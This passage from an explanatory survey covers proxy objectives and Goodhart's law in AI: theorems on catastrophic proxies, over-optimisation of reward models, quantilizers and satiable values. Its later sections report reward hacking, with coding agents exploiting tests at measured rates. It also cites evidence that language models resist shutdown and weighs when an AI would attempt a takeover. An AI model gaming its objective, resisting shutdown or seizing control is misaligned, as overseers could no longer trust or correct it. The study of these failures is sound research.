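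Neth gives the example of a university department that measures its success by counting publications. The department might gain from publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if their significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it, and the department would be worse off than before it started counting.

Both conditions assume less about value than compactness does. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from worse to better, which can have gaps. Minimal Balance needs only an account of which states are best. Someone who doubts that numbers can measure value could therefore accept either condition.

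A ranking, however, doesn't show how much value is lost. If true value is *x* + *y*, the AI that starts at (3, 3) destroys 29% of the initial value. On the S-shaped curve, the same change lowers true value from about 0.998 to 0.986, a loss of roughly 1%. Actual Balance holds in both cases, though only the first loss looks serious.

To measure losses, Neth must again assume that value has a meaningful numerical scale. He defines the *ideal proxy loss* as the gap in value between the best feasible state and the one the proxy leads to, which is about 2.4 in the original example. The *actual proxy loss* is the drop in value from the starting point to the proxy's result, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). A proxy can still be the sensible choice if the burden of finding and measuring true value would outweigh the ideal proxy loss.

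The argument also relies heavily on Actual Balance. The theorem shows that the AI will minimise what the objective omits, but the judgement that the world can't do without one of those things comes from this condition. That judgement is easy to accept for human survival but harder for, say, the variety of fonts. The argument is therefore strongest against objectives that someone could write in a sentence, since these omit nearly everything. It is weaker against an objective learned from many examples, which, like Grace's face generator, may rarely omit anything essential.

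### Time, trade-offs and other kinds of proxy

The theorem describes where optimisation ends, but not how quickly it gets there. In the example that starts at (3, 3), the AI's first changes were improvements, and a system that stopped soon enough would have done only good. Neth accepts this limitation but thinks it would be foolish to hope that we will all be dead before proxies fail. Experiments would have to determine how much optimisation it takes before real systems begin to do harm.

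The model also assumes that the AI can always trade a little of an unmentioned feature for something it wants, but real features often depend on one another. Suppose people in the happiness and beauty example can't be happy in ugly surroundings, so that happiness can never exceed beauty by more than 1. An AI that maximised happiness alone would have to keep beauty at about 2.74 to raise happiness to 3.74. True value would be 6.47, or 97% of the best possible, even though the objective doesn't mention beauty.

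A defender could reply that such connections hold only until a more capable system finds a way around them, as in Arbital's argument that a powerful AI could produce happiness without freedom. That may be true of many connections, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because it assumes that no feature supports another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that optimising a proxy more strongly doesn't always yield less of what people want from it. The result depends on the measure, the environment and the choices available.

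Neth calls a proxy that depends on only some of the relevant features a *subset proxy*. He points out that there are other kinds, such as a proxy that depends on something that isn't valuable in itself but has correlated with value in the past. For example, a hospital that cares only about health might reward the number of appointments. The theorem can cover this case, because its proof requires only that the proxy rises with each feature it includes. If appointments and health draw on the same budget, an AI that maximises appointments will minimise health, however closely the two were correlated before.

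A proxy could also include every relevant feature but combine them wrongly, perhaps by weighting them all equally. The theorem does not apply to such a proxy because it has no unmentioned features to minimise. However, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of these proxies can be catastrophic too.

### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider several ways to avoid the harm. The most direct is to have the AI keep every unmentioned feature unchanged. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a gain in true value. With beauty fixed at 3, the AI in Neth's example would stop at a true value of 6.58. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to make an AI leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

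Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting a person update the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because an AI might destroy much of an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain before the first update. They therefore assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it gives up unmentioned features only when a gain in the proxy requires it. The person then builds the proxy from the features with the highest *sensitivity*, the true value gained per unit of budget used. For small enough changes, a higher proxy score then means higher true value. The person has to replace the proxy before the AI moves too far, so the AI must not change the world faster than people can react.

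Combining the two methods can reach the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive features, and the AI keeps everything else fixed. In the recommendation example, the scarcest features are the most sensitive. The designers would first have the system trade some diversity for revenue, then some well-being for engagement, and repeat these trades until all four features approached 5.

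Neth's main objection is that this method requires measurements that people lack, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. Any feature might have to enter the proxy at some stage, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also know how much each contributes to true value in every state the AI reaches. Keeping the remaining features fixed requires measuring those too. The proof also relies on compactness, which Neth has already rejected. He still accepts the broader lesson that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent it from failing. Using several proxies at once may also help, but they could all omit the same thing.

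### Stopping early

Neth's own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", requires less information because people don't need to measure every feature, only to know whether things are getting better or worse. They build the best proxy they can and let the AI optimise it. If true value starts to fall, they stop the AI, look for a better proxy and try again.

Stopping the AI early works well in the happiness and beauty example if the AI spends the unused budget before it cuts into beauty. Starting from (3, 3), people would stop it at a true value of about 6.58, which is 99% of the best possible. Even from (2, 2), where full optimisation is a slight improvement, stopping early is much better, because true value peaks at 6 before it falls to 4.25. In general, stopping early doesn't guarantee any improvement, since true value might begin to fall immediately.

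A fall in overall value is hard to notice. Neth points out that the effects of optimisation may be delayed, and that people may not be able to tell how well things are going overall if they can't measure much of what matters. They could also mistake the cause of a change, since a natural disaster might make the world worse while the AI was doing good, or an unrelated improvement might hide the harm it was doing.

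Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy breaks down, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Under Neth's method, nobody has to predict that point, but people do have to recognise it while they can still act. In his example, true value declines smoothly, so people have time to react. If an AI took beauty from 3 to 0 in a single step, people would have no such warning, and stopping afterwards would not undo a permanent loss.

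The AI also has to let people switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Even so, he thinks making an AI accept shutdown is arguably easier than constructing the ideal proxy for every state of the world.

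## Can an objective that covers everything people care about still go wrong?

An objective can include everything people value and still score a few outcomes wrongly or give the right features the wrong weights. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross and colleagues study whether a test could screen out dangerous objectives of these kinds. They imagine researchers who train an AI agent until its objective is similar enough to human values to pass the test, then let it optimise the world without further correction. They describe three such tests and prove that harmful objectives can pass each one.

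### Optimisers and catastrophic proxies

Cross and colleagues define an *optimiser* as a rule that takes an objective, a starting probability for each state of the world and a number *k*, which represents optimising power, and returns new probabilities. If *k* is zero, the probabilities stay the same. As *k* rises, the expected score on the objective never falls. As *k* grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states with the highest possible score or close to it. One example is the *Boltzmann optimiser*, which multiplies each state's starting probability by *e* to the power of *k* times its score, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

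A proxy is *catastrophic* if optimising it harder and harder drives expected true value down to that of the worst state. If expected true value ends up at or below some higher threshold *η*, the proxy is *η-catastrophic*. Both definitions require this to happen for every optimiser and every set of starting probabilities. An objective that ranked the best and worst states joint first would therefore not count, although an agent pursuing it might well choose the worst.

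"Catastrophic" is also relative to the states in the model. If an agent only chooses what to cook, a catastrophic proxy may lead to nothing worse than a dull dinner.

### One wrong score out of four

In the first model, the world has a finite number of states, and people and the agent each score every state from 0 to 1. The test limits the share of states on which their scores differ.

The paper's example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. A single turn causes a delay, but if both trains turn, they crash.

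| Arrangement | People's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four arrangements, so it passes any test that allows disagreement on a quarter of them, but its favourite arrangement is the crash. If a Boltzmann optimiser starts with all four equally likely, the probability of a crash is 25% when *k* is 0, 70% when *k* is 10 and over 99.99% when *k* is 100.

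The same construction works in any finite world where people regard no state as perfect and don't value all states equally. The proxy copies every human score except the worst state's, which it changes to 1, the perfect score. A test can therefore rule out catastrophic proxies only if it allows no errors. For example, a junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 arrangements, and an agent could agree with people on 99.9999% of them and still rank the worst one highest.

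If people do regard some states as perfect, a proxy needs more errors to be catastrophic, because it must underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one. Suppose people and the agent both gave the trains going straight a score of 1, the maximum. The crash could then only tie for first place, and some optimisers would choose the better of the two. Values that many outcomes would fully satisfy, like those of Forethought's easygoing moral views, therefore leave more room for error. But an agent that is indifferent between a smooth journey and a crash is still unsafe, because it might choose the crash.

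This test counts errors but ignores their size, and the agent's error about the crash is as large as an error can be. Suppose the test instead guaranteed that every score was within 0.05 of the human one. The agent's choice could then be at most 0.1 worse than the best state, because the agent could overrate its choice by at most 0.05 and underrate the best state by at most 0.05. *STARC* (2023) defines ways to measure the distance between two reward functions, with a similar guarantee. If the distance is small, optimising one function loses little by the standards of the other, even in the worst case. To measure an agent's distance from human values, however, researchers would need to know what people value even in situations nobody has considered.

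Overrating a bad state is usually more dangerous than underrating a good one. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a general limit on how much a decision-maker can lose by optimising a proxy. Underestimates do little harm as long as the proxy scores at least one good option about right, but a single large overestimate can do serious harm. If the railway agent scored both arrangements with one turn 0, it would be wrong about half the states and still send both trains straight on.

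### A spike that the test misses

In the railway example, the agent can be completely wrong about one arrangement without being wrong about any similar ones. The second model makes such isolated errors harder by requiring scores to change continuously from one state to the next. Each state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. People and the agent must each give at least one state a score of 0 and at least one a score of 1.

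The researchers choose a tolerance *α*, a rate *β* and a way of picking test states at random. The agent passes if its score for a test state has a probability of less than *β* of differing from the human score by more than *α*. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can always pass, however small *α* and *β* are and whatever people value. They construct one as follows.

1. Start with the human scores and find a state that people score at 0.
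2. Lower the highest scores and raise the lowest ones by at most half of *α*, so that no state scores exactly 1 or 0.
3. Around the worst state, add a narrow spike that rises to 1 at that state.
4. Add a similar spike down to 0 around some other state, so that the scores still cover the full range.
5. Narrow both spikes until the probability that a test state falls inside either one is less than *β*.

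The agent now ranks the state at the tip of the upward spike above every other state. With enough optimising power, it brings about that state, which is the one people like least, even though the agent's scores are within the tolerance everywhere outside the spikes.

Suppose states have one dimension, test states are spread evenly and *β* is one in a million. Each spike must then be narrower than half a millionth of the world's width. With more dimensions, the spikes can be much wider. In ten dimensions, a spike that extends a tenth of the way across the world in every direction fills about one four-billionth of the world's volume. It takes three numbers to specify the position of a single atom, so a realistic world has far more than ten dimensions. Random tests could therefore miss an error that covers a very wide range of states.

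If researchers knew which state was worst, they could test the agent on it directly, and the agent would have to score it about right. But the agent's score could still spike at a state very close to it, so optimisation could reduce true value almost to zero.

### The right features at the wrong rates

The third model builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of proxies that omit features, but its proxy includes every feature that people value, and the score rises whenever any of them increases. Cross and colleagues call this a *tradeoff proxy* because it may still differ from true value in how much of one feature makes up for a loss in another.

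Suppose people value an outcome with amounts *a* and *b* of two features at 2*a* + *b*, while the agent values it at *a* + 2*b*. How much harm this difference does depends on which combinations of *a* and *b* are possible.

- If the features share a budget of 10, people would spend it all on *a*, for a value of 20. The agent spends it all on *b*, which people value at only 10.
- If the squares of the features can add up to at most 100, people would choose about 8.9 of *a* and 4.5 of *b*, for a value of 22.4. The agent chooses the reverse, which people value at 17.9, or 80% of the best.
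- If each feature can reach 10 whatever the other does, both choose 10 of each, and the wrong weights do no harm.

Cross and colleagues prove that the worst result of optimising a tradeoff proxy is the point on the *Pareto frontier* that people like least. The frontier consists of the states where no feature can increase unless another decreases. An agent with a tradeoff proxy always ends up on the frontier, because from any other state it could increase one feature without reducing another.

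Every point on the frontier scores highest under some tradeoff proxy. On a graph, the possible combinations of two features form a region, and for any point on the frontier you can draw a downward-sloping curve that touches the region only at that point. Some objective that rises with both features gives equal scores to every point on the curve and lower scores to everything below it, so the frontier point is the best the agent can reach. In the example with squares, the frontier point that people like least has 10 of *b* and no *a*. People value it at 10, less than half of the best possible value, and an agent that maximised *a* + 100*b* would end up almost exactly there.

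The paper gives the example of a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, the agent may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible, leaving satisfaction at its minimum, just as it would if the objective didn't include satisfaction.

At least an agent on the frontier wastes nothing. It also usually cannot bring about the worst possible state, since a state on the frontier is normally better than some other state in at least one respect and no worse in any. Cross and colleagues call the exceptions possible but "not terribly natural". However, the frontier may not be very reassuring if one of the features is the number of people alive, because a state with nobody in it could be on the frontier if it had enough of something else people value.

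### Possible or likely?

These theorems prove that bad proxies exist but don't show how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural". They expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with humanity if the test is strict. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, they would need a probability distribution over proxies, which their models do not include.

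This is a serious limitation. For any exam, you can imagine a student who gets every question right but would be wrong about everything else in the subject. Exams are still useful, because people who learn enough to pass are rarely like that.

The likelihood of catastrophe depends on how large the errors are, not just how many there are. Suppose an agent at the junction with 20 switches has the wrong score for one arrangement in a thousand, and people give no arrangement more than 0.9. If each wrong score is a random number between 0 and 1, the highest of the thousand or so wrong scores will be about 0.999. The agent will choose that arrangement, so on average it will do no better than by setting the switches at random. If instead no error is larger than 0.05, its choice will be within 0.1 of the best. Both agents have exactly the right score for about 99.9% of arrangements, but only the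 first poses a real danger of catastrophe.

Trained systems sometimes give very high scores to bad results. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a second system that scores its answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model learned to exploit this and kept doing so until training collapsed. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues used a reward model that scored each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. Some language models learned to answer "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to give no answer. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it scored each step without information about whether anything came after it.

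*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a reward model can fit its data well and still fail in this way. Training pushes the language model towards answers that were rare or absent in the data, where a good fit guarantees little. Routine checks can miss the problem. In the *CriticHack* (2026) experiments, robots increasingly acted on the wrong object as training went on. Two standard checks missed this because the robots' success rate was rising and the reward model still distinguished successes from failures.

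These errors show that learned objectives can have something like spikes, but the spikes were on useless answers, not the worst possible ones. Thorstad accepts that some errors in AI systems' goals will escape detection, but he argues that no known example of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the error needed for a catastrophe, and that many examples involve very simple systems. A more worried reader could reply that these systems were too weak to reach a truly terrible outcome.

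### Treating means as ends

A more natural error is to reward something people want only as a means to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. In the second case, an AI assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will keep serving them when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slight confusion between means and ends can lead to the worst available result. It is an earlier paper by the researchers who calculated how much information a safe objective needs. Its main example has three states.

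- The *common state* has a reward of 0. Whenever the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability *ε*.
- The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- The *terminal goal* has a large reward, *M*. The agent then returns to the common state.

People want the agent to earn the highest possible average reward per step. Suppose *M* is 1,000 and *ε* is 1 in 100. An agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 999 every 102 steps, or about 9.8 per step.

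Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of *M*/20, or 50, instead of −1. Under the proxy, going round the whole cycle earns 1,050 every 102 steps, or about 10.3 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 50 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

Any proxy reward above about 9.9 for the instrumental goal would keep the agent there. That error is only about 1% of the largest reward, but the agent rarely gets the largest reward, and the error is more than the 9.8 per step that a perfect agent could earn.

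In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a state is roughly the total future reward that an agent can expect from it, compared with the long-run average. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because it is one step away from a reward of 1,000. Marklund and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if the proxy is a weighted average of reward and value, with any positive weight on value, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal when *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough. With the numbers above, a 2% weight on value is sufficient.

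The example is so sensitive because the agent can't reach the terminal goal often but can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

### How natural is this error?

Developers can easily make this error when they learn a reward function from people's choices. In a common method, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm looks for rewards that would explain their preferences. The algorithm assumes that people consider only what happens in each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen next, as *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues. For example, they might prefer a clip of a robot approaching a door to a clip of a robot standing still, although neither robot has achieved anything yet.

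Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way and each clip shows a single move, the algorithm learns value instead of reward, however many comparisons it is trained on. In the three-state example, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever *M* is above about 1.01, which is barely enough to make moving to the terminal goal worthwhile. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

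Researchers have seen similar behaviour in practice. In a 2018 experiment, an agent was trained to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. It had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In a 1998 experiment, an agent rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to circle the goal without ever reaching it. Language models have made related mistakes. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, adding up the rewards for all the steps in a solution encouraged a model to think about problems without solving them. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models split simple operations into needless steps to raise their scores.

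Confusing means with ends is a much more natural error than the spike, because a common training method can produce it even when working as designed, whereas the spike has to be constructed deliberately. But the proof about means and ends applies only to the three-state example, while the spike defeats the test in every world that the continuous model covers. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be more widespread, though they think their definition of the error is probably too strict to fit real systems exactly. The harm also depends on which means the agent gets stuck on, since an agent that stays at the top of a ladder achieves nothing but doesn't endanger anyone.

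They give a more worrying hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then gradually increases the time. A therapist that learned to value these early successes might keep repeating them, because a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward.

Researchers have developed ways to prevent or delay such failures. A method from 1999 rewards an agent for progress but takes the reward back if the progress is lost, so the agent gains nothing by going round in circles. Cheng and colleagues had some success scoring each solution by its worst step. When they added up the steps' rewards instead, training collapsed after 25 rounds. With worst-step scoring, a model trained only on the reward model's scores did well until about round 270, when it began to exploit them.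 Training was more stable when they also supplied the correct answers to a tenth of the problems. A program can check whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, but nobody has a comparable check for most of what people value.

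## How hard must an AI optimise before these errors matter?

A system can do well for some time with a flawed objective, as one of Cheng and colleagues' language models did before it began to exploit its reward model. The harm an error does therefore depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard and how widely the system searches for outcomes that score well on its objective. If AI systems never search hard enough to reach outcomes whose scores are badly wrong, the errors may not matter much.

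### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics.

The version of Goodhart's law most relevant to powerful AI is *extremal Goodhart*, which Carlsmith describes as the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for the fragility of value. A slightly wrong utility function may correlate with the right one among the limited options a system usually considers. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, where the correlation may disappear. If it disappears completely, the top-scoring outcome is worth no more on average than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to people. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, because it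 still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation fails.

The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share track for many stops, so passengers going to those stops can board any of the trains. The lines then split and end on opposite sides of the map. Most moral theories give similar answers about theft and charity but imply very different futures when someone takes them to extremes.

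A correlation can hold across most of a range and fail at the highest values. Suppose a language model writes equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a reward model scores them. The right answers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The wrong answers' scores average 0 but vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Answers included | Share that are right |
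|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Score above 1 | 66% |
| Score above 2 | 63% |
| Score above 3 | 50% |
| Score above 4 | 26% |
| Score above 6 | 0.9% |

A fairly high score is evidence that an answer is right, but wrong answers' scores extend higher than right answers' scores, so an extremely high score is strong evidence that an answer is wrong.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses cases like this for *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes *n* answers and returns the one with the highest score. It gives a rough formula for the *n* at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one:

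*n* ≈ exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

In the example, this is e², or about 7. It would be e⁸, or about 3,000, if the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5. So a modest improvement in a reward model can delay the failure for a long time without preventing it.

### Heavy and light tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a proxy score as the sum of true value and an error. It calculates how the average true value of outcomes scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. The result depends on the error's *tail*, which is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average adult, while wealth has a heavy tail because a few people are many thousands of times richer than average.

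If the error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail, an extremely high score is almost always due to an enormous error, so it gives almost no information about true value. As the score required for selection rises, average true value falls back to what it would be without selection. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit, and more optimisation is always better.

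"Catastrophic" here means only that the optimised result ends up no better than a typical option. If the options are a language model's ordinary answers, users get an ordinary answer. The result is a disaster only if a typical option is a disaster, as it would be for an AI choosing among all possible arrangements of matter.

Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. Suppose the reward model gives some useless answers a score of a million. A language model that gave such an answer once in every thousand replies, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise its average score by about 1,000. If the error's tail is heavy enough, such answers are not very rare in the original model's output, so the penalty for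 giving them more often is small.

Kwa and colleagues also checked how open reward models scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one result was ambiguous. They could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so they could not rule out rare, enormous errors.

### Errors that depend on true value

The reassuring result for light tails assumes that the error is independent of true value, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. In one of their examples, true value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about every outcome worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the middling outcomes in between, its errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The chance that an outcome truly deserves a score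 of 10 is less than one in 10²², but middling outcomes get that score by mistake far more often. Strong selection for a high proxy score therefore almost always finds a middling outcome, even though much better ones exist.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-n sampling when true value has an upper and a lower limit. If errors are independent of true value and follow a bell curve, the average true value of the selected output keeps rising towards the maximum as n grows. If the errors have a somewhat heavier tail, that value levels off above the average for all outputs. If the tail is very heavy, it falls back to that average.

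When scores are least reliable for the worst outcomes, even bell-curve errors can make best-of-n sampling worse than choosing at random. As *n* grows, the highest scores come from the outcomes with the most variable errors, regardless of their true value. In one set of simulations, true values ranged from about −1.73 to 1.73, and the theory predicts that the true value of the selected outcome would eventually approach −1.73. A reward model in these simulations could rank answers with 83% accuracy and still fail this way.

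Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that value and error are independent. When both follow bell curves and value varies more, stronger selection keeps increasing true value, even if the two are correlated. They call this case *benign*, even though the score becomes nearly useless for ranking the top outcomes against each other.

Their other example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where value is lowest, so optimisation drives value down to its minimum. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had earlier called this the *strong* form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimisation does harm, as opposed to the *weak* form, in which it is merely useless. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold might divide expected value by four with one tail and by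 eight with a lighter one. Developers therefore need to know which outcomes the proxy overrates as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

Some errors do no harm however hard the AI optimises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that if an answer's wrong score is below the model's initial average, training generally doesn't move the model towards that answer. The error is then usually harmless unless the answer was one of the best.

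### Why weak tests miss strong failures

The result of best-of-*n* sampling depends almost entirely on the top 1/*n* of scores. Gui and colleagues use this to prove a limit on what tests can reveal. Suppose a reward model is flawed only for the highest-scoring millionth of answers. With *n* at 1,000, the flaw can change the average result by at most 0.1% of the range of possible values. With *n* at several million, it can determine nearly every result.

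Good results at one level of optimisation therefore don't guarantee good results at a much higher level, so it is hard to say in advance how much optimisation is safe. But a system whose search stays weak may never encounter the flaw.

### Measured over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling with *n* up to 60,000.

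The stand-in's score, which the experiment treats as true reward, first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. For best-of-n sampling, true reward *R* followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original behaviour, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. True reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed it with *n* up to 60,000.

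Larger proxy reward models and more training data generally gave better results. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the distance at which true reward peaked. This suggests that a more capable model does not necessarily exploit a reward model sooner, at least over this range.

The fall in true reward rules out the simplest explanation, that true reward and an independent error both follow bell curves. If the two varied equally, each extra point of proxy score would include half a point of true reward, so true reward would never fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in these experiments depended on true reward.

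Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward they could reach rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

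where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Doubling the gain through data alone would mean raising *M* to its fourth power, for instance from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Developers can therefore allow more optimisation as they collect more data, but only slowly.

Over-optimisation does not always occur, however. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than average. The other six were all in programming. With one reward model, choosing the top-scoring program out of 32 instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

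### Reward hacking in recent models

AI agents that write and run software can also tamper with the tests that score them. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 1,300 attempts at very long software projects. In 13.8% of them, the agent took at least one action that looked like an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear way round the tests. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these submissions, so none earned reward. The audit could detect only exploits that left traces, so the true rates may be higher.

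The rates varied greatly between models. Among models given 200 attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26% of attempts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. These differences suggest that the rate depends strongly on how developers train a model, as well as on how capable it is.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes hacking more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that, in one test, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning. According to the survey, this result covers only one model family, and rates from different tests should not be pooled.

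*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) tracked successive models on five sets of agent tasks. Reward hacking generally became more common with new releases until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend, so more capable models don't always hack more. The rates also depend on how many opportunities to hack each task offers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes methods for measuring reward hacking as still underdeveloped, and many rely on AI judges that read an agent's reasoning afterwards.

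These studies show that current systems find and use flaws in their objectives. They measure how often agents cheat, but not how much true value falls as optimisation increases, and a faked software test is much less serious than the loss of everything people value.

### Objectives that are cheap to satisfy

An AI might have little reason to optimise to an extreme if its objective is *satiable*, meaning that it can get nearly everything it wants with modest resources. Suppose an AI can get 99% of its maximum score by cooperating with people, and the remaining 1% only by taking over the world. If a failed takeover would leave it with a score of zero, it should try only if its chance of success is above 99%. Carlsmith asks whether developers could make an AI's values satiable. Satiable values would help most while a takeover remained risky, because an AI that was certain to succeed would still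 gain something by trying, unless it also objected to takeovers.

An AI could also accept any option that is good enough. Kwa and colleagues note that such an agent could be described as choosing at random among outcomes above a threshold. This helps only if the threshold is low enough. In the example with right and wrong answers, an agent that accepted any score above 1 would be right 66% of the time, but one that required a score above 6 would almost always be wrong.

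Limiting an objective can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades shares. If its developers capped the rewards for profits and losses, it would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

### Rules and rivals

An objective can also score actions directly. A rule against loosening safety limits or rewriting the simulator would have stopped Marklund and colleagues' power-grid agent, however well its plan scored. But people have to write or teach such rules, and a capable agent might find a harmful plan that breaks none of them.

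Rules also reduce the appeal of advanced AI. Marklund and colleagues point out that people could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves. If they trained the agent only to imitate human actions, it would be less likely to find a cure that no human would have thought of.

Rivals might also restrain each AI, though Carlsmith found no compelling example in which this would help a bystander. Competition could even make AIs optimise harder, since a company whose systems pursued profit more aggressively might drive more cautious companies out of business.

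### Quantilizers

Marklund and colleagues cite several earlier proposals for limiting optimisation, including Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016). A quantilizer ranks a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, by their expected score. It then picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 1%, instead of taking the best one.

A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of a range of ordinary actions makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was in that range. If one in a million ordinary actions would be disastrous, its chance of choosing one is at most one in 10,000, even if its objective ranks all the disasters first. A maximiser with the same objective would choose a disaster every time. Best-of-n sampling has a similar safeguard, because choosing the best of 100 random actions can't make any action more than 100 times as likely.

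This protection weakens if the AI makes many decisions. With a one-in-10,000 risk each time, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%. The protection also requires ordinary actions to be mostly safe. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer that chose from the top 1% would almost never choose it.

### The Goldilocks theorem

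Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe objective for a very capable agent requires an impractical amount of information, but prove that a limited agent can do some good with very little information. They call this result *Goldilocks' Law*.

The agent starts with a mixture of default policies, which are the best choices for an agent that knows nothing about the world or people's values. It then chooses a new mixture that maximises

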